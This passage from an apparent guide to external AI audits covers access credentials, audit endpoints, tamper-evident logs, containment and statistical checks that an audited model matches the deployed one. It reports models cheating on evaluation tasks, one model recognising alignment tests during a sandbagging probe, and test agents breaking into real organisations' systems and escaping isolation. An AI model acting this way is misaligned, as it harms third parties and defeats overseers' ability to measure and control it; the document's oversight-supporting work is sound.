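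Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. The auditor could try to get round the limit by opening 50 accounts, but the insurer's fraud team would have good reason to block them. A better solution is to put a higher limit in the credential.

That limit must be set in the unit the endpoint counts. If a conversation has six customer messages and each takes one request to the model, 8.3 conversations a minute means about 50 requests a minute. A limit of "10 a minute" is enough if the endpoint counts conversations, but if it counts requests, the ten-day test will take 50 days.

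If the auditor finds one failure in the 2,995 conversations about stolen bicycles, the observed rate is well below 1 in 1,000, but the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 630. A plan that allows one failure for each type of loss needs 4,742 conversations per type, or 189,680 in total, which is 13.2 a minute over ten days.

The auditor must choose between these plans before starting. Beginning with 2,995 conversations and extending the test to 4,742 only if a failure turns up would give a bad system a second chance to pass. An assistant that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time, so the auditor could no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

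The zero-failure plan needs fewer conversations but is more likely to fail a good system. An assistant that fails only 1 time in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the insurer has stated, would still have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 conversations, so it would miss the standard on about ten of the 40 types. Under the plan that allows one failure in 4,742 conversations, it would miss the standard on about three. The auditor and the insurer in this example choose the larger plan and add some spare conversations for trial runs and technical faults.

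The full credential could then read as follows.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The insurer, for its own systems |
| Holder | Ana Ruiz, lead tester at the audit firm, and the test program she runs; tokens tied to a key on her work computer |
| Purpose | Test 1 (wrong exclusions) and test 2 (approval of refusals) in the audit plan of 15 February 2027 |
| Conversations: resource and actions | Version 4.2 of the assistant at the audit endpoint, with the system prompt, filters and policy documents that customers get; start conversations and read replies |
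| Conversations: limits | 200,000 in total, up to 20 a minute and 12 customer messages each; 5 to 18 March 2027; invented customers only; payments and emails simulated |
| Settings: resource and action | The system prompt, policy documents and filter settings of version 4.2; read |
| Refusals: resource and actions | Records from 1 September 2026 to 28 February 2027, without names or addresses; compare approval and sending times for all refusals; open up to 500 full records of the auditor's choice |
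| The developer's model | The developer agrees to issue one-minute tokens to the insurer's server for one frozen model version; each token names Ruiz and the insurer; a separate quota of 240 requests a minute |
| Not allowed | Changing settings, turning off filters, reading reasoning text or activations, obtaining token probabilities, fine-tuning |
| Expiry | One hour for each of the auditor's tokens, which she can renew; 21 March 2027 at 23:59 UTC for the whole credential |
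| Revocation | The insurer or the audit firm can cancel at once and must give a written reason within one working day; the insurer tells the developer immediately; all three test this on the first day |

The two tests need different limits. The statement about approvals covers every refusal, so a sample could easily miss a single refusal that contradicts it. The auditor therefore compares the times for all refusals, which reveals little about any customer, and opens full records only when something looks wrong or for spot checks.

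The separate quota protects the insurer's customers. At 20 conversations a minute with up to 12 messages each, the test could send 240 requests a minute to the model. If those counted against the insurer's normal allowance, customers with real floods might have to wait.

As a Rich Authorization Request, the permission to hold conversations would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "type": "claims_audit_conversation",
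  "locations": ["insurer-audit-endpoint"],
  "identifier": "assistant-4.2",
  "actions": ["start", "read_reply"],
  "max_total": 200000,
  "max_per_minute": 20,
  "max_customer_messages": 12,
  "first_day": "2027-03-05",
  "last_day": "2027-03-18"
}
```

The first four fields come from the standard, although a real record would normally give the endpoint's full address. The insurer would have to define the other five itself and program its endpoint to enforce them. The settings and the refusal records would each need a separate record so that their permissions don't combine.

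### When the scopes are wrong

When a credential's scope is too narrow, the problem usually shows up quickly, as a run of refused requests in the endpoint's log or a test that ends before reaching its planned sample. It is harder to notice if people work around it. An auditor may borrow a colleague's token, or ask the insurer's staff to run a query and send the results, which gives the insurer control of the evidence. In either case, nothing in the log looks wrong. A programme should ask auditors every few days what they have been unable to do, and compare the number of completed runs with the plan.

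A scope that is too broad causes no errors, so nobody complains about it. The programme can find it by comparing the permissions it granted with the ones the auditor has used. If Ruiz had permission to read two years of conversation logs and had opened none by the end of the first week, the insurer should ask her whether the plan still needs them. She may be planning to read them last, so lack of use doesn't prove that the permission is unnecessary. Queries unrelated to the stated purpose are a stronger sign that the scope is too broad, but by then someone has already used the extra access.

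A credential that nobody revoked shows up as activity after the audit has ended, or as an account belonging to someone who has left the audit firm. It may also sit unused for years until somebody steals it. The simplest check is to try the credential the day after it should have expired, at both the insurer's endpoint and the developer's. The insurer should also look for copied data that the auditor still has after revocation, such as customer records on a laptop, and get written confirmation that the audit firm has deleted whatever it doesn't have to keep as evidence.

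## Setting up the audit endpoint and containing what runs on it

Ana Ruiz's credential entitles her to 200,000 conversations with the insurer's claims assistant, but the insurer's engineers still have to build the endpoint for them. If they configure it badly, all her replies could come from the wrong system, or the assistant's designers could read her questions in advance. An endpoint that serves AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own, must also keep the test from affecting anyone outside it. This containment failed in several external tests in the summer of 2026.

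### Which system answers

The auditor can query the live product, a copy of it or a safeguards-off version.

The live product gives the best evidence of what customers experience, because it includes real data, real staff and any installation mistakes by the engineers. But testing it can do damage. Ruiz would be filing invented claims in the system that pays real ones, and handlers would have to deal with them. Her invented refusals would also mix with the genuine approval records she needs for her second test.

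With a copy, the engineers can freeze the version, raise the rate limit and simulate payments and emails. That suits Ruiz's first test, which needs many conversations. The copy won't reproduce every fault of the live system, such as replies that time out on the night of a storm, and she still has to establish that the copy matches what customers use.

"Safeguards off" can mean two things. The company may switch off the separate filters that screen messages, which leaves a model that still declines some requests by itself. Or it may supply a model trained to answer anything, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only". An auditor who mistakes the first kind for the second could take a refusal for a lack of ability. Either kind helps show what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but the auditor needs the safeguards on to measure how often they fail. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety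 ecosystem with external testing* (2025), its cybersecurity and biosafety testers have used versions both with and without mitigations.

The software around the model also affects what an audit finds. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this software the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules through which a model carries out a task. It cites a cyberattack test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest limit. An endpoint with a low token limit can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless. Ruiz, by contrast, wants to know how the insurer's product treats customers, so she should use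 the product's own harness without improving it.

Providing an audit endpoint is sometimes impractical. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become after hostile fine-tuning, but few outsiders had the equipment to find out, so it ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results. Such a review can expose a badly designed experiment, but the assessors have to trust that the company ran it as described.

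### What comes back with the answer

Ruiz needs each reply to come with the time, the version that produced it, and a note of any error or filter that affected it. If the assistant times out and sends a standard apology, her grading program might count that as a pass, because the apology doesn't include a statement that the policy excludes the loss. A few thousand such passes would make the assistant look better than it is.

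When auditors test claims about concealment, the model's reasoning text can change how they interpret a good result. The OpenAI playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. Apollo would have had little reason to doubt the reassuring result if it had seen only the answers.

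### Who sees the tests

The people who build and train the system should not see the auditor's tests. If the insurer's product team notices thousands of conversations about stolen bicycles, it can add a line about bicycles to the system prompt. The assistant will then do well in the audit but handle questions about stolen scooters no better than before. This can happen without any dishonesty, because an engineer who finds a wrong answer in a log will want to fix it.

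The training team could do more lasting damage by training the developer's next model on logs that include the test. The model may then learn the answers, and no auditor could use those questions again. For this reason, *Best Practice* recommends keeping questions or answers private. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, wrote it for third-party evaluators.

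Published contract terms protect the developer's secrets better than the tester's. The excerpts released by OpenAI treat the tester's work product and all output from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. The excerpts include no promise to keep the tests away from OpenAI's training teams, though the full contracts may. OpenAI has offered some testers zero data retention, which means it does not store their messages or the model's replies.

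Zero retention keeps the tests private but destroys evidence that an investigator might need. A developer still has to watch its audit endpoint for thieves and dishonest testers. A programme can reconcile privacy with monitoring by assigning the monitoring to people who don't build the AI systems.

Automatic filters would scan the audit traffic and send alerts to a small security team that has no part in product design or training. Each alert would give the category and time but not the text. Two members of the team would have to agree to open the text, record why, and tell the auditor within a day, or tell the programme's operator instead if they suspected the auditor. Both the insurer and the developer would need such a team, because Ruiz's questions pass through both companies.

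The contract should also keep audit traffic out of training data and product statistics. Ruiz can put a unique string of characters in her test files so that the developer can later search its training data for direct copies, though the search would miss paraphrases.

### Logs and fixed versions

Ruiz and the insurer may later disagree about what the assistant said, and each has a motive to edit the record. They can make editing detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the text does. The endpoint computes a fingerprint for each log entry from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

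*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Each evening, Ruiz and the insurer sign the latest fingerprint and send it to the programme's operator. If someone later alters entry 500 of 9,000, every fingerprint from the 500th onwards changes, and the last one no longer matches the signed copy.

The chain can't detect a request that the endpoint never logged, so Ruiz's test program should number its requests and keep its own log, and a daily comparison of the two logs will expose any gaps. The insurer's log can keep her questions private by storing a fingerprint of each one instead of its text. An engineer might guess a short question and check whether its fingerprint matched, so her program adds a random string to each question before computing the fingerprint. In a dispute, she reveals the question and the string so that anyone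 can recompute the fingerprint.

The log should cover the settings as well as the conversations. The SC Media opinion column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out months later whether a fault in the test set-up affected their runs. That requires a record of the version and configuration, who approved them and what changed.

During the audit, the insurer should keep the model, system prompt, filters, tools and policy documents fixed, and give notice of any change. Some security fixes can't wait, but the insurer can still send a notice the same day describing exactly what changed. Ruiz then has to decide which tests to repeat.

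A late change to the assistant could use up her credential's limit of 200,000 conversations. Her plan needs 189,680, but if the insurer patches the assistant after the first 100,000 and she starts again, she needs 289,680 in all. At 20 conversations a minute, these would take about ten days, so she might still have time to finish if the insurer raised the limit at once. The programme should settle in advance who pays for repeated work, and the insurer should pay when it caused the change.

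Auditors also have to announce their own changes. When METR expanded its task set and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new set-up, which the OpenAI playbook notes with approval.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much an auditor can learn from a fairly generous endpoint. OpenAI supplied:

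- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without safeguards, both through an API
- the model's raw chain of thought, also through an API
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up OpenAI's Codex harness
- updated answers to key claims from a risk questionnaire that METR had piloted earlier

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness, for example by exploiting faults in the test to find the expected answers. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

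It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That conclusion may well be right, but it was based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, the auditee, had supplied. Better access would not have solved the measurement problem, which arose because the model could cheat at the tasks.

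METR was also somewhat reassured by the incidents of misbehaviour that OpenAI shared with it, reasoning that monitoring that caught fairly overt cheating and concealment would probably catch something worse. It gave weight to the fact that OpenAI does not train the model against its chain of thought, because such training would push the model to hide its intentions. However, OpenAI chose which incidents to share, and the access it listed did not include the internal logs that METR would have needed to look for others.

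This looks like AAL-1 work. METR likewise told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, noting that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

### How many days evaluators get

A well-built endpoint is of little use if it opens three days before launch. miclchen compiled the evaluation lengths that developers and evaluators have disclosed, with help from an AI model and spot checks by hand. The list omits evaluations of undisclosed length, so it may not be representative.

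| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
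| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |

Of the releases since the start of 2025 in miclchen's list, only GPT-5 could have met the European code's figure of 20 business days, and only if METR kept its access until release. Three working days is 15 per cent of the code's figure. Apollo Research also received Claude Opus 4.6 before release but gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

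Set-up uses some of the few days allotted to the evaluation. If the auditor spends the first morning on a failed login and the afternoon on an undocumented error, a three-day evaluation loses a third of its time. A programme should let the auditor rehearse on a model that is already public, and start counting the days only after a complete test run has worked on the endpoint.

Politics can also shorten access. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) quotes Britain's AI minister as saying in October that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

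### Clean rooms, company laptops and site visits

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Somebody might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its outputs, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. There might also be an accidental leak, a stolen credential, or access that continues after the work has ended. The paper focuses on risks to the developer. The Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, carried out the project with Google's support.

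A clean room is a closed workspace, physical or on a remote server, where auditors can read sensitive material but cannot copy it out. It suits training records and source code. Someone has to check whatever the auditors want to take away, including their notes, and that person can slow the audit down or learn where it is heading. The checker should therefore look only for secrets, have a deadline, and report to someone other than the managers whose work is being audited.

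Company-issued laptops let the auditee block copying, install its own security software and wipe everything at the end. They also let it record what the auditors type. Transluce faces this problem in its embedded assessment, where it uses devices supplied by OpenAI. Such recording may be acceptable for test results, but auditors should write draft conclusions and discuss staff interviews on their own machines.

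Working on site makes it easier to ask an engineer what a log entry means and keeps the most sensitive files inside the building. However, travel is expensive, and auditors who have only a few days on site may run out of time before they reach the important records. Ruiz's conversation test does not justify on-site work because the controls in her credential are enough.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave protects both sides' secrets. The hardware keeps the enclave's contents encrypted, so even the owner of the machine cannot read them. The processor can also sign a statement of what software it is running.

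*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's test, so neither side used real secrets.

Each side first provided a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test program using the mock versions, and both organisations read and approved the code. They could check the enclave's signed statement before sending it the encrypted model and questions. The enclave ran the program, released the results only to the researcher and shut down. Both sides could review each action in a shared log.

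The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest reaching agreement, and they would probably need much longer to approve a real test of thousands of questions on a model worth billions of dollars.

The pilot left several problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. A frontier model needs many processors, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could leak information. The two sides also had to trust NVIDIA and Microsoft, which checked the enclave's statement.

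A later pilot used real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's replies. This is an important advance, although Flash-Lite is a small model and OpenMined is describing its own software.

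An enclave works well for keeping the tests private, but it also prevents the developer from watching them for misuse. The developer has to rely on approving the program beforehand and limiting what leaves the enclave. That works well for a fixed list of questions, but it makes following up a strange reply difficult because every new program needs another approval.

### When tests reached real organisations

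In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test caused security breaches, whereas most discussion of test security before that year had been about people stealing models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The Indian Express reported that the models were running in outside testers' environments, and that Anthropic blamed misconfiguration. SC Media reported that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

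On 4 August OpenAI published a statement, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, about two further incidents. In one, a model broke into a real website during a test by Irregular, a security-testing company. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them, and the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. OpenAI said Irregular had found no impact beyond that site's own data. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single test scenario, so an error by one supplier affected several developers.

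In the other test, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to make conditions realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

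The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring noticed it on the 28th, and staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledged that monitoring built for the test could have caught it sooner. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. (OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in the same month arose in its own internal testing.)

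Instructions did not contain the agents in either case. Irregular's environment did not match what the models had read about it, and AISI had not told its agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI now says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### What developers and testers then asked for

Anthropic published the most specific rules. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and on 31 August it announced the tests could resume if testers accepted new practices. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists the main ones. Tests must run without internet access in a hardened sandbox, an isolated environment with extra protection. Before the real test, the model must search the sandbox for weaknesses under close human supervision. Testers must monitor continuously and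 check whether each task is possible.

AISI's experience supports the last rule. In some of its runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. But some agents went too far even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

OpenAI's August statement promised a review but set no rules. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies risky tests and agrees their scope, what it expects on isolation, credentials and monitoring, when a test must stop, and whom testers must notify. In October, OpenAI began training its own frontier models without internet access, using stored web pages instead. It also says that most evaluation does not need the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Disconnecting a test helps, but the test still needs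 monitoring, because the agents OpenAI used to test the new arrangement found ways out of their isolated machines. OpenAI says it has since fixed these weaknesses.

Test providers mostly announced changes to their own practice. Irregular described work on documenting set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments, and planned a white paper on containment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI was then able to resume most of its evaluations.

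These demands fall mainly on testers, but the developer is usually the first to learn that a new model is better at finding weaknesses or more inclined to exceed its instructions. Testers should require that information before they design the sandbox, along with prompt warning of any incident elsewhere with the same model. OpenAI shared information about such incidents with METR, so the request is realistic.

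Cutting off the internet also limits what some tests can show. An auditor testing what an agent could do with a real attacker's resources will learn less if the offline copy lacks them. The auditor can connect the test to a short list of approved addresses, or report a narrower finding. Open internet access should require a written reason and a second person's approval.

Ruiz's test needs only two outside connections, to the developer's model and to a simulated email service. The endpoint should block everything else.

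### When something goes wrong

On the fifth day of Ruiz's test, a configuration error lets the assistant send refusal letters to a dozen real customers. The programme needs a procedure for such errors that she and the insurer agreed on before the audit began.

The first step is to suspend the credential and stop the test. Either side should be able to do this at any hour without asking a manager, and the insurer must also tell the developer to refuse further requests. The written notice should make clear that suspension is not an accusation.

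The insurer's engineers then disconnect the affected machines to preserve the evidence, but do not wipe or restart them, since restarting can destroy records held in memory. Both sides copy their logs and sign the latest fingerprints. Ruiz keeps her earlier results, and the insurer may not use the incident as an excuse to read her remaining questions.

Notification should start before anyone fully understands the cause. OpenAI says that Irregular notified it on 29 July and that AISI did so on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. AISI had good reason to establish the facts first, but a short preliminary warning would have let the developers look for the same behaviour elsewhere. A programme could require the first notice within 24 hours and a fuller account within a week. The insurer also has to tell the programme's operator, any regulator the law names, and the customers who received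 false refusals.

Before restoring access, the two sides find the cause, search earlier runs for the same fault, test the repair and decide which results still count. The wrong letters may not affect the recorded conversations, but a fault in the assistant's settings would. Ruiz then gets a new credential, with its expiry date extended by the number of days lost. If the insurer has repaired the fault but still won't reopen the endpoint, she should report the refusal as a scope limitation.

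## Checking that the audited system is the one users get

An audit endpoint has its own settings, so it can answer differently from the product. An engineer may load an old configuration file on the endpoint, or the company may update the product during the audit without updating the endpoint. The endpoint and the product may also run different filters, sometimes at the auditor's request. A company could also deliberately give the auditor a better-behaved system. In all these cases the report describes a different system from the one users get, however carefully the auditor tested it.

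Car regulators learned from Volkswagen that a product can behave differently in a test than in use. In 2015 the company admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured the cars correctly, but only under test conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them.

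AI services have also changed without their users knowing, usually by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Three times that year, users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with a modified system prompt. Its maker blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the other. An auditor using a separate endpoint could easily have missed all these changes.

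An auditor can check that the audited system is the one users get by comparing the two systems' answers, asking for cryptographic evidence of what is running, or inspecting the company's deployment records.

### Comparing the answers

The auditor sends the same prompts through the audit endpoint and through ordinary customer accounts. The answers will differ even if the systems are identical, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Switching off the randomness doesn't solve this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched it off for 100 prompts and compared commercial services with their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

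The auditor therefore needs a two-sample test, which estimates how often two samples from the same source would differ as much as these do. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built one for language models. Their test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It then combines three averages:

*D* = *s*(audit, audit) + *s*(customer, customer) − 2 × *s*(audit, customer)

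Suppose two answers from the audit endpoint agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from customer accounts, but an answer from the audit endpoint and one from a customer account agree at only 14. Then *D* is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If the systems were the same, *D* would be close to zero.

To find out whether 12 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, relabel them at random as "audit" or "customer", and recalculate *D*, repeating the relabelling and recalculation a thousand times. If the real *D* is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the systems differ. When the systems are identical, the auditor will wrongly conclude that they differ about 5 per cent of the time.

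A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured it by comparing original models with altered copies. Some copies stored their weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantisation), and others added a hidden statistical pattern to their text (a watermark). With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. It was much less likely to detect the mildest loss of precision.

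The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful because the auditor can't know in advance which part of a system someone has changed.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed by as much as if the provider had substituted another company's model. Each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers didn't share the results with any provider before publication.)

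Cai and colleagues had less success with the same method. On smaller models, its power to detect quantisation stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. An auditor should therefore first try the test on a deliberately altered copy supplied by the developer and count how often it detects the change. If it rarely does, a pass on the real comparison is almost no evidence that the systems match.

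The choice of prompts also affects which differences the comparison detects. In the audit of Llama endpoints, coding tasks and general instructions exposed more differences than Wikipedia passages did. An auditor reporting on medical advice should use medical questions, along with some general prompts to catch changes elsewhere.

Simpler methods miss subtle substitutions. When Cai and colleagues asked models for their size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style could tell quantised models from the originals with only about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. On one set of multiple-choice questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2 per cent and its quantised version 77.8 per cent.

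An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can use customer accounts more sparingly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes one answer per prompt from the service under test and many from the trusted copy. It scores each answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers. If the models are the same, these ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest across prompts.

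Zhu and colleagues' method works with ordinary prompts, so it suits a product that limits how much each customer can ask. But the trusted copy must score text it didn't write, and most audit endpoints would need an extra function for that.

Comparing answers requires little help from the company. The auditor needs access to the audit endpoint, some customer accounts, and written permission to run automated tests through those accounts. For a product like the home insurer's claims assistant, the company also has to stop invented customers from triggering real payments.

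A significant difference shows that the two systems behaved differently on these prompts, but not why. The cause could be new weights, another filter or a faulty server. A pass shows only that any difference was too small for the test to detect reliably. A pass is weaker evidence against deliberate deception, as Goyal and colleagues' experiment with substituted answers suggests.

### How many prompts a refusal rate needs

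Often the auditor cares about one behaviour more than the general distribution of words. Suppose a model behind an audit endpoint refuses 90 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack, and the auditor wants to know whether the public product refuses only 85 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, the number of prompts needed on each side is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

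The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the gap the auditor wants to detect.

Detecting smaller gaps takes many more prompts. Telling 90 per cent from 87.5 per cent takes about 2,500 on each side, and telling 90 from 89 takes about 14,700. At 80 per cent power, the auditor will miss a real five-point gap one time in five. Raising the power to 95 per cent increases the sample from 680 to about 1,130 prompts on each side.

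The formula treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated. Sending the same 680 prompts to both systems usually makes the comparison more precise, because if one system refuses a request, the other probably will too. But the prompts must differ from each other, like the conversations in the insurer's audit.

Customer accounts may slow the test down. At ten conversations an hour, the limit in the insurer example, one account would need 68 hours for 680 conversations. The auditor should spread the audit endpoint's conversations over the same hours, since an update halfway through could otherwise look like a difference between the endpoints.

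**Passing the test doesn't prove that the two systems match.** Suppose the audit endpoint refuses 612 of 680 requests (90.0 per cent) and the public product refuses 598 of them (87.9 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from the product refusing 1.3 percentage points more often than the endpoint to 5.4 points less often, so the auditor can't rule out the five-point gap that prompted the test.

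If the report has to state that the systems match, the auditor should use an equivalence test. Before either sees the results, the company and the auditor should agree on the largest acceptable gap between the systems. The auditor then tests whether the data rule out a larger one. If both systems really refuse 90 per cent of requests, testing each with about 620 prompts gives an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap is under five percentage points, with at most a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting a gap of five points or more.

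### Substituted models and later changes

A deployer may be wrong about which model it uses, especially if it buys access through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services.

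One method, called fingerprinting, sends chosen prompts to an endpoint and compares the replies with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints tested, eleven failed the check and three more differed substantially from the official versions. In a separate test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent correctly through the official service but about 37 per cent through resellers.

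Zhang and colleagues caution that poor performance shows only that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official model, since an unreliable server could also cause it. They treat a fingerprint that matches a specific other model as stronger, but still probabilistic, evidence of substitution. Passing once also doesn't show that the endpoint will serve the same model next week. An auditor of a deployer should therefore ask who supplies the model, and see the contract, before spending money on fingerprinting.

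*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses the same problem for models that show users a summary of their reasoning. It proposes that a trusted auditor, holding secret verification material, check a model's identity from those summaries alone. Its premise is that similar models often behave so alike that style and output are a poor guide to which one is answering.

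Repeated checks have to be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends the single letter "x" and reads the probabilities the model gives to the first token of its reply. These fluctuate a little between requests, so the test compares their averages over time. On altered copies of five small models, it achieved an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.67 for Gao and colleagues' test, and sometimes detected a single step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

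The researchers applied the method to 189 commercial endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 were real. The method also needs token probabilities, and on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach returned them.

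The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues removes that requirement. It searches for short prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. With randomness set as low as possible, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce either word now always produces the same one. Three answers to each of five such prompts were enough for an AUROC of 0.9, at about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The method found eight lasting changes in 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days.

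An auditor who checks an unchanged system every day for 30 days, using an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, has about a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by adding up evidence in a statistic that stays valid however often the auditor checks it. The method uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints, so the auditor doesn't have to find new ones after each change.

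Automatic monitoring suits the months after an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional deep assessments with automatic monitoring of an API's behaviour and of drift in its configuration. An alert shows only that something has changed, so someone then has to find out what changed and whether it affects the audit's conclusion.

### Attestation, hashes and proofs

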